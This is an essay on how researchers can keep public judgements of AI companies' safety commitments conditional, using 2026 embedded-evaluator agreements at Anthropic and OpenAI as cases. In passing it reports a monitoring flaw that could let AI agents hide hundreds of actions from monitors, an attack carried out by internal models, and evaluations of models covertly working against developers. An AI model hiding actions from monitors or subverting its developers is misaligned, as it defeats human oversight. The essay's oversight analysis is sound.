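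Anthropic changed its bug bounty after a dated request from Stein-Perlman, but it had already committed to the change and was lagging behind its competitors. The reminder may have brought the change forward. Anthropic could easily meet the request because other companies had shown how to run such a programme, and it would have struggled to refuse because it had already agreed in principle.

Anthropic had much further to go on access. According to *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list from about the same time, Anthropic gave deep access to only one outside researcher. In his reply to Stein-Perlman, Hatfield-Dodds said that qualified auditors and standards for auditing AI safety did not exist yet. Anthropic would have had to decide which of many applicants to admit, whether their security was good enough, and who could say what about the results. These questions needed answers,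 though a company can also use them to put off a decision. Anthropic and its evaluators spent the next two years answering some of them. Stein-Perlman also asked Anthropic to protect its next class of models against most attacks by leading state hackers, a request he himself thought unrealistic.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that requests to "do more X" were not very useful, because Anthropic had usually considered doing more and decided against it. Some of the requests were vague enough to deserve this objection. Stein-Perlman called his own point about lobbying "murky" and began several others with "maybe". His requests would have been harder to dismiss if he had named a competitor that already did what he was asking. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied contain such examples. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised to have outsiders audit its compliance every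 year. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which may explain why it did so well on SaferAI's criteria, but other companies can still copy the clause.

Criticism may also make a company less open. Hatfield-Dodds wrote in the discussion that he regularly had colleagues check his comments before posting them, and that people treated honest mistakes as lies. He called the community around AI safety "by far the most hostile" environment he spent time in, and thought this was why many of his colleagues avoided public discussion. One critic replied that Anthropic's staff found it stressful to defend the company's plan because the plan made little sense. Even if the critic was right, outsiders learn less when employees stop answering them.

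Stein-Perlman added a note two and a half days later. He still thought the list was fine, but said publishing it had been "a poor use of everyone's attention".

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry faced a similar problem of trust in the 1980s. Much of the public regarded it as dangerous after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its American trade association launched a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, with codes of practice for members. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to negative public perception.

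*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. King and Lenox found no evidence that members were improving their environmental performance faster, and some evidence that they were improving more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

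A company that joins such a programme benefits from the reputation of membership whether or not it does the work. If nobody expels or fines inactive members, membership is most attractive to companies that need a better image but don't want to pay for better equipment. Non-members also gain from the industry's improved reputation, so every company has less reason to make an effort.

King and Lenox did not assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in other ways. The comparison could also miss a benefit that reached both groups, for example if non-members copied the codes. Their study is still better evidence than anyone has about AI commitments, because it follows companies' performance over time. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, compared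 with 41% for other companies. Because they looked at companies only once, their comparison can't show whether membership improved conduct.

Praising AI companies just for signing a commitment can reward those that don't keep it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Six of them had not done so when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. Praise for all the signatories would have rewarded those six as much as the companies that had published. It is safer to praise a company for something beyond signing, such as a finished audit.

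California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. But it is unclear what would count as a violation, and a developer can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less.

Responsible Care's history after the study is more encouraging for critics. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal government report, the research had a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. He is describing his own influence, but the credit came from a third party, and none of the AI scorecards has yet received such credit. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had modernised its management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The attacks of September 2001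 are an obvious alternative explanation for the security programme.

Lenox told the newspaper that the chemical industry as a whole had become cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. If he was right, pressure on the industry worked better than its members' promises did. He and King could measure the performance of members and non-members because American plants had to report their toxic emissions. Researchers have no comparable record of what AI companies do out of public view.

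### Private influence

Private advice rarely passes the same test, because outsiders usually can't see what the adviser asked for or when. Anthropic's revisions after METR's reviews are an exception, since METR published its objections before and after the changes. In Stein-Perlman's case, Anthropic received most of the requests privately before he posted them, so if they did lead to a change, outsiders couldn't tell whether the private message or the public post caused it.

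Advisers are also poorly placed to judge their own influence. They notice when a suggestion appears in the final text, but may not know that employees had already made it. Companies have reasons to flatter them, because an adviser who feels listened to is less likely to complain in public.

None of this shows that private influence is weak. A company may accept a correction more easily when it doesn't have to admit a mistake publicly. If an adviser stops a bad clause from being published, the public may never learn of the clause or her objection. A lack of visible successes is therefore to be expected whether private advice works well or hardly at all.

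But people who rely on such influence to justify their silence are asking others to accept it on trust. In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's list, one critic said that people had repeatedly answered her complaints about Anthropic by saying that things looked better behind the scenes, but could not tell her what she was missing. She accepted that she might think better of the company if she knew. An adviser can improve on this a little by keeping dated copies of her requests and noting which ones the company had already planned to meet. If she is later free to publish these records, others can check how much difference she made.

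## How to keep a public judgement conditional

A researcher who comments publicly on a safety commitment has to word her judgement so that people can't easily read more into it than she meant. She also has to be free to publish it, and if the company has shown her non-public information, that may depend on a contract. Both problems became practical in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their offices and then negotiated over what those evaluators could publish.

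### What to put in the statement

The statement should give the version and date of the commitment it judges. Otherwise a company can keep quoting praise for a text it has since replaced. Anthropic has dropped the concrete test results that Paul Christiano praised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, but someone reading his post today could take it as support for the current policy. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for expert bodies that governments would license to check AI systems. When a developer updates a model, the body would have to reassess the model before applying an old finding to the new version.

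She should also say which claims she is judging, because people may take praise for one part of a company's work as praise for the rest. Kalkar and colleagues want findings to apply to a defined system and use, never to a developer or brand in general. Even a serious assessment can be narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo will ask whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when the models are at work inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Reassuring answers to all four would not show whether a thief could steal the models or a terrorist could use them.

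Readers tend to assume that an expert who approves of a policy has checked whether the company follows it. She can prevent this by stating what she has read, what she has been told and what she has not seen. One sentence may be enough: "I have read the public policy, and an employee told me that the tests are finished, but I have not seen the results."

Her statement should also disclose her ties to the company, so that readers can allow for them and don't first learn of them from a hostile article. She should be specific, because "I have worked with the company" could mean an unpaid afternoon or half her income. She should mention payments, free computing, any pending request for access, close friends or relatives on the staff, and any contract that limits what she may say. Such a contract is especially important to disclose because it may explain why she has not criticised something.

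The statement should also name an observation that would end her support. Without one, she may judge each weakening of a policy separately and find each one tolerable. It should be something the public can see and the company can control. Christiano's condition, that RSPs must not make effective regulation less likely, meets neither requirement. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, so a supporter of its current policy could say that she will withdraw her support if seven months pass without one. She would also have to specify what the report must contain, or Anthropic could keep her support by publishing a short, vague one.

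Finally, she needs a date for review, because an observation can't change her judgement if nobody is looking for it. By then she may have moved to another subject, or she may depend more on the company and find it awkward to withdraw her support. If the statement lapses on a stated date unless she renews it, she can end her support without attacking anyone, and a journalist can see that an old quotation has expired. Some statements will lapse only because their authors were busy, but that is better than leaving them in force for years because nobody had time to review them.

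Attaching conditions makes a researcher's statement longer and less useful to the company's press office, which may quote somebody else. The researcher then loses some influence over how people see the policy. But if the company would only have quoted her without her conditions, the quotation would have misled people.

### What the contract has to allow

A researcher who has read only public documents can publish a conditional judgement whenever she likes, but an evaluator with access to internal systems has to negotiate permission to publish several parts of it, preferably before she starts, while she can still turn the work down.

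The most important term is editorial control, the power to decide what a published report says. If the developer must approve the report, readers see only the judgements it was willing to release. Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise they call an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but requires it to disclose that the assessment took place, when, and for what purpose. This might persuade reluctant developers to take part. But Charnock and colleagues also warn that people may treat the fact that a review took place as evidence that a developer's practices are adequate. An evaluator who accepts an exit clause should therefore announce it at the start, so that people know what a missing report could mean.

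Evaluators can come under pressure even when they control the text. According to Reuters, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their findings. They also disclosed that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. No contract could have removed that worry, but readers can allow for it because the evaluators disclosed it.

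Most developers will insist on a right to redact, so the contract should define what they can remove. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this rule barely limited OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues summarise a narrower rule that Dario Amodei proposed. It would let the developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

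Companies can interpret such categories broadly, though. For example, a company whose main asset is its research methods can call a great deal commercially sensitive. Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity as the reason for its heavy redactions to METR's November report. An evaluator therefore also needs the right to tell readers when a redaction has weakened the case for one of her conclusions.

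METR and Redwood did not have that right in an earlier project. From 21 July to 11 August, they each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed something worse. The two groups also had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

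Funding and other business ties affect how far readers can trust what gets published. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded work. Charnock and colleagues draw on these conditions when they recommend that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, take no payment that depends on the result, and have no significant commercial ties to the developer. A flat fee doesn't reward a favourable result, but the evaluator may still want to please the developer to win the next contract. A ban on significant commercial ties could exclude firms such as Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic.

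The contract should also require notice before access ends. If the company can end access overnight, an evaluator who is about to publish a criticism may lose the chance to check it. Charnock and colleagues want both sides to agree access rights in advance, partly so that a developer can't restrict them halfway through a review, and they want the developer to explain any refusal of a request. A contract could extend these protections to the ending of access, for example by requiring sixty days' notice and a written reason, which the evaluator would have the right to publish. A company would need to suspend access immediately after a security breach, but it could still explain its decision afterwards.

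### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team, whatever its competitors did. The team would have ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to internal risk assessment staff. He considered such evaluators essential to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

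OpenAI soon published principles for this work. It wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and assessors to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the principles also gave developers time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but without a time limit, a company could release a model before the public learned what was wrong with it.

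The evaluators' open letter appeared in the same month, signed by more than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Independent evaluation was one of its four measures, but the accord didn't specify how the reviews should work.

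Anthropic announced Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. "Evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report," Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters. An outsider asked to comment that week could have praised the decision to have an evaluator, but could not yet have endorsed the terms of its access and reporting.

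In October, Reuters reported that the negotiations had not matched the pledges. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person said redactions cause arguments because what a company regards as valuable intellectual property may be just what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

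Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of full reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

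The report relies on anonymous sources and one contract that Reuters had seen, and one source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. But the part that Anthropic confirmed in its answer is important, because a right to approve reports is the kind of control Amodei had said evaluators should be free from. If Anthropic treated Faculty as a new firm, Faculty would have the least freedom to publish of the evaluators, as well as the most other business with Anthropic.

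METR got much better terms from Anthropic later that month. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The table compares four of these five arrangements. The details of OpenAI's agreements come mainly from Transluce, Apollo Research and OpenAI's announcement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
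|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up intended in early 2027 | Not confirmed |
| Access | Six staff, with access close to that of internal risk assessors | Six staff, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
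| Publication | METR decides | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | One report under Transluce's control, with no results on internal-only models | METR can publish its findings |
| Redaction | Allowed, but METR can dispute it publicly | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
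| Payment | None | Not confirmed | None, though OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | None |

Goodfire's arrangement is less like an audit. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's staff, and publish some of what they learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's owners could still profit if OpenAI made another offer, so anyone who cites Goodfire's findings should mention that possible gain.

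The terms for Apollo and Transluce would let them publish most of what belongs in a conditional statement. Both can publish their own conclusions and explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected them. Transluce will also publish a list of the extra access it requests, with OpenAI's answers, so readers can see what it tried to examine and couldn't. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings.

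Transluce will test at least one of the models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about them. Internal models carried out the Hugging Face attack, so these may be the results that the public most needs. Transluce could find an internal model deceptive and report it to OpenAI and the board's committee, while its public report covered only the released models. Readers should therefore not treat a reassuring public report as evidence about the internal models.

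Apollo is also limited in how it can use what OpenAI employees say. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold data if sharing it is technically infeasible, would endanger security or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data just because it looks bad. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

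This rule could prevent Apollo from publishing an engineer's mistake or a rumour. It also lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging fact out of the report if Apollo cannot access the records. Readers would then learn that Apollo could not confirm something, but not what it was.

### First step or retreat

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they clearly fell short of Altman's pledge. The pilots are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI restricts whom they can talk to. He pointed out that none of the four groups would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which made Mowshowitz suspect that the company was backing away from it.

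The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October were more certain of this. According to thezvi, they said the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors really have an employee's access and are not "hired to do a specific job". He thought OpenAI was now treating Altman's promise as an "awkward overpromise". All three had a grievance against the company, but they had also worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, so they knew what outsiders had needed to see.

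Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale objected to the restrictions on interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who can speak only to people the company has chosen may never meet an employee who knows about a problem. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would be easy to misread because "we found no evidence of subversion" may mean either that Apollo looked everywhere or that OpenAI didn't let it look.

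OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request statements about things they have learned informally. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was balancing deep access against security, confidentiality and oversight.

Some of these reasons are good. Trade secrets can leak, and a company may want to learn from six people before it admits more. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the agreements fell short of the promise, because there were no standards in September either. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty and still gave METR broader access in October. OpenAI could have avoided much of the criticism by writing that the pilots did not yet meet Altman's pledge and giving a date by which it expected to meet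 it.

### Three statements about the same agreements

Imagine a researcher who has read all the public announcements on 17 November. She knows that OpenAI has admitted four groups voluntarily, that Apollo and Transluce control their conclusions, that OpenAI can redact their evidence, and that the access falls short of an employee's. She could use these facts to write an unconditional endorsement:

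> OpenAI has opened its offices to four respected outside groups and is giving them deep access to its internal models and systems. The groups will publish reports on their work. This is a good example of accountability, and other companies should follow it.

OpenAI could defend every factual claim in it, though "deep access" is the company's own description. Most readers would still conclude that Altman had kept his promise. They would also expect to hear about any serious problem the evaluators found, but the restriction on Transluce's report makes it doubtful that they would.

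A criticism could use the same facts:

> In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. The November agreements do not provide it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, Apollo may speak only to approved staff, and METR's first assessment covers one training run. No group has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI should set a date for providing the promised access or say that it has dropped the promise.

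This statement is accurate and ends with a demand that people can check later, but it leaves out the evaluators' right to publish unfavourable conclusions. A critic doesn't have to list everything good about an agreement, but someone who read only this statement might wrongly think OpenAI controlled the reports.

The conditional endorsement has to be longer:

> I support the terms that Apollo and Transluce announced in November 2026, as a first step. They give evaluators less access than Sam Altman promised in September, but allow them to publish unfavourable conclusions and explain how redactions affected their work. I have read the announcements but not the contracts. OpenAI does not pay me, but I have asked it for early access to its next model. I am not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices, which these groups have not yet assessed. I will withdraw my support if OpenAI blocks a report,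 or if either group says that restrictions prevented it from answering its main questions. My support ends on 30 June 2027 unless Transluce's broader follow-up has begun and I have publicly renewed my support.

She makes her support depend on what Apollo and Transluce say about the effect of the restrictions, and both have the right to publish their views on this. This condition also covers an inconclusive report. She doesn't make her support depend on whether OpenAI removes a finding for being unfavourable, because OpenAI would cite confidentiality and she couldn't prove otherwise. She chose 30 June because OpenAI and Transluce intend the follow-up for early 2027, so a delay past that date would be hard to explain by scheduling.

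### What a headline keeps

Few people will read all of that. These invented headlines show what an editor might do with each statement:

| Statement | Possible headline | What readers of the headline miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional endorsement | "Safety expert welcomes OpenAI's outside checks" | Almost nothing she said |
| Conditional endorsement | "Safety expert welcomes OpenAI's outside checks" | The shortfall in access, her request to OpenAI, what would end her support, and the date |
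| Criticism | "OpenAI broke promise on outside checks, says safety expert" | The details of the access, and her demand for a date |

The two endorsements get the same headline. In the third case, the editor has also made the criticism stronger, since the critic wrote only that the agreements do not provide what Altman promised, and OpenAI could still provide it.

The real headlines varied in a similar way. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported the event without judging it, while the headline of the NPR story on Boise State Public Radio included both the announcement and the researchers' worry that it wouldn't be enough. Mother Jones gave the strongest verdict in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article supports it with details, including OpenAI's power to approve members of the research teams and to set different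 terms for each group. But "at all" goes too far for Apollo and Transluce, which can publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. The article also discloses that Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the headline doesn't mention this.

A researcher can choose which part of her judgement is easiest to cut. If she tells a reporter, "I welcome these pilots, although they fall short of the pledge," an editor can cut everything after the comma. She could say, "These pilots give evaluators less access than Altman promised, but they are worth having." If the editor cuts the second half of that, readers lose her support, but what remains is true and not falsely reassuring. OpenAI can also repeat the praise itself, but has little reason to mention the shortfall. A researcher who worries more that companies will stop making voluntary improvements if they get only criticism might prefer to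 put the praise first, but she should expect people to quote her as a supporter.

She should also publish the full statement on a page she controls and give reporters the link. METR's revised endorsement of RSPs never reached some of the forums that had copied the original, and she can't prevent the same thing from happening to her statement. But she can put the current status of her support at the top of her page, with the date it began, lapsed or ended, so that anyone who finds an old quotation can check whether she still stands by it.
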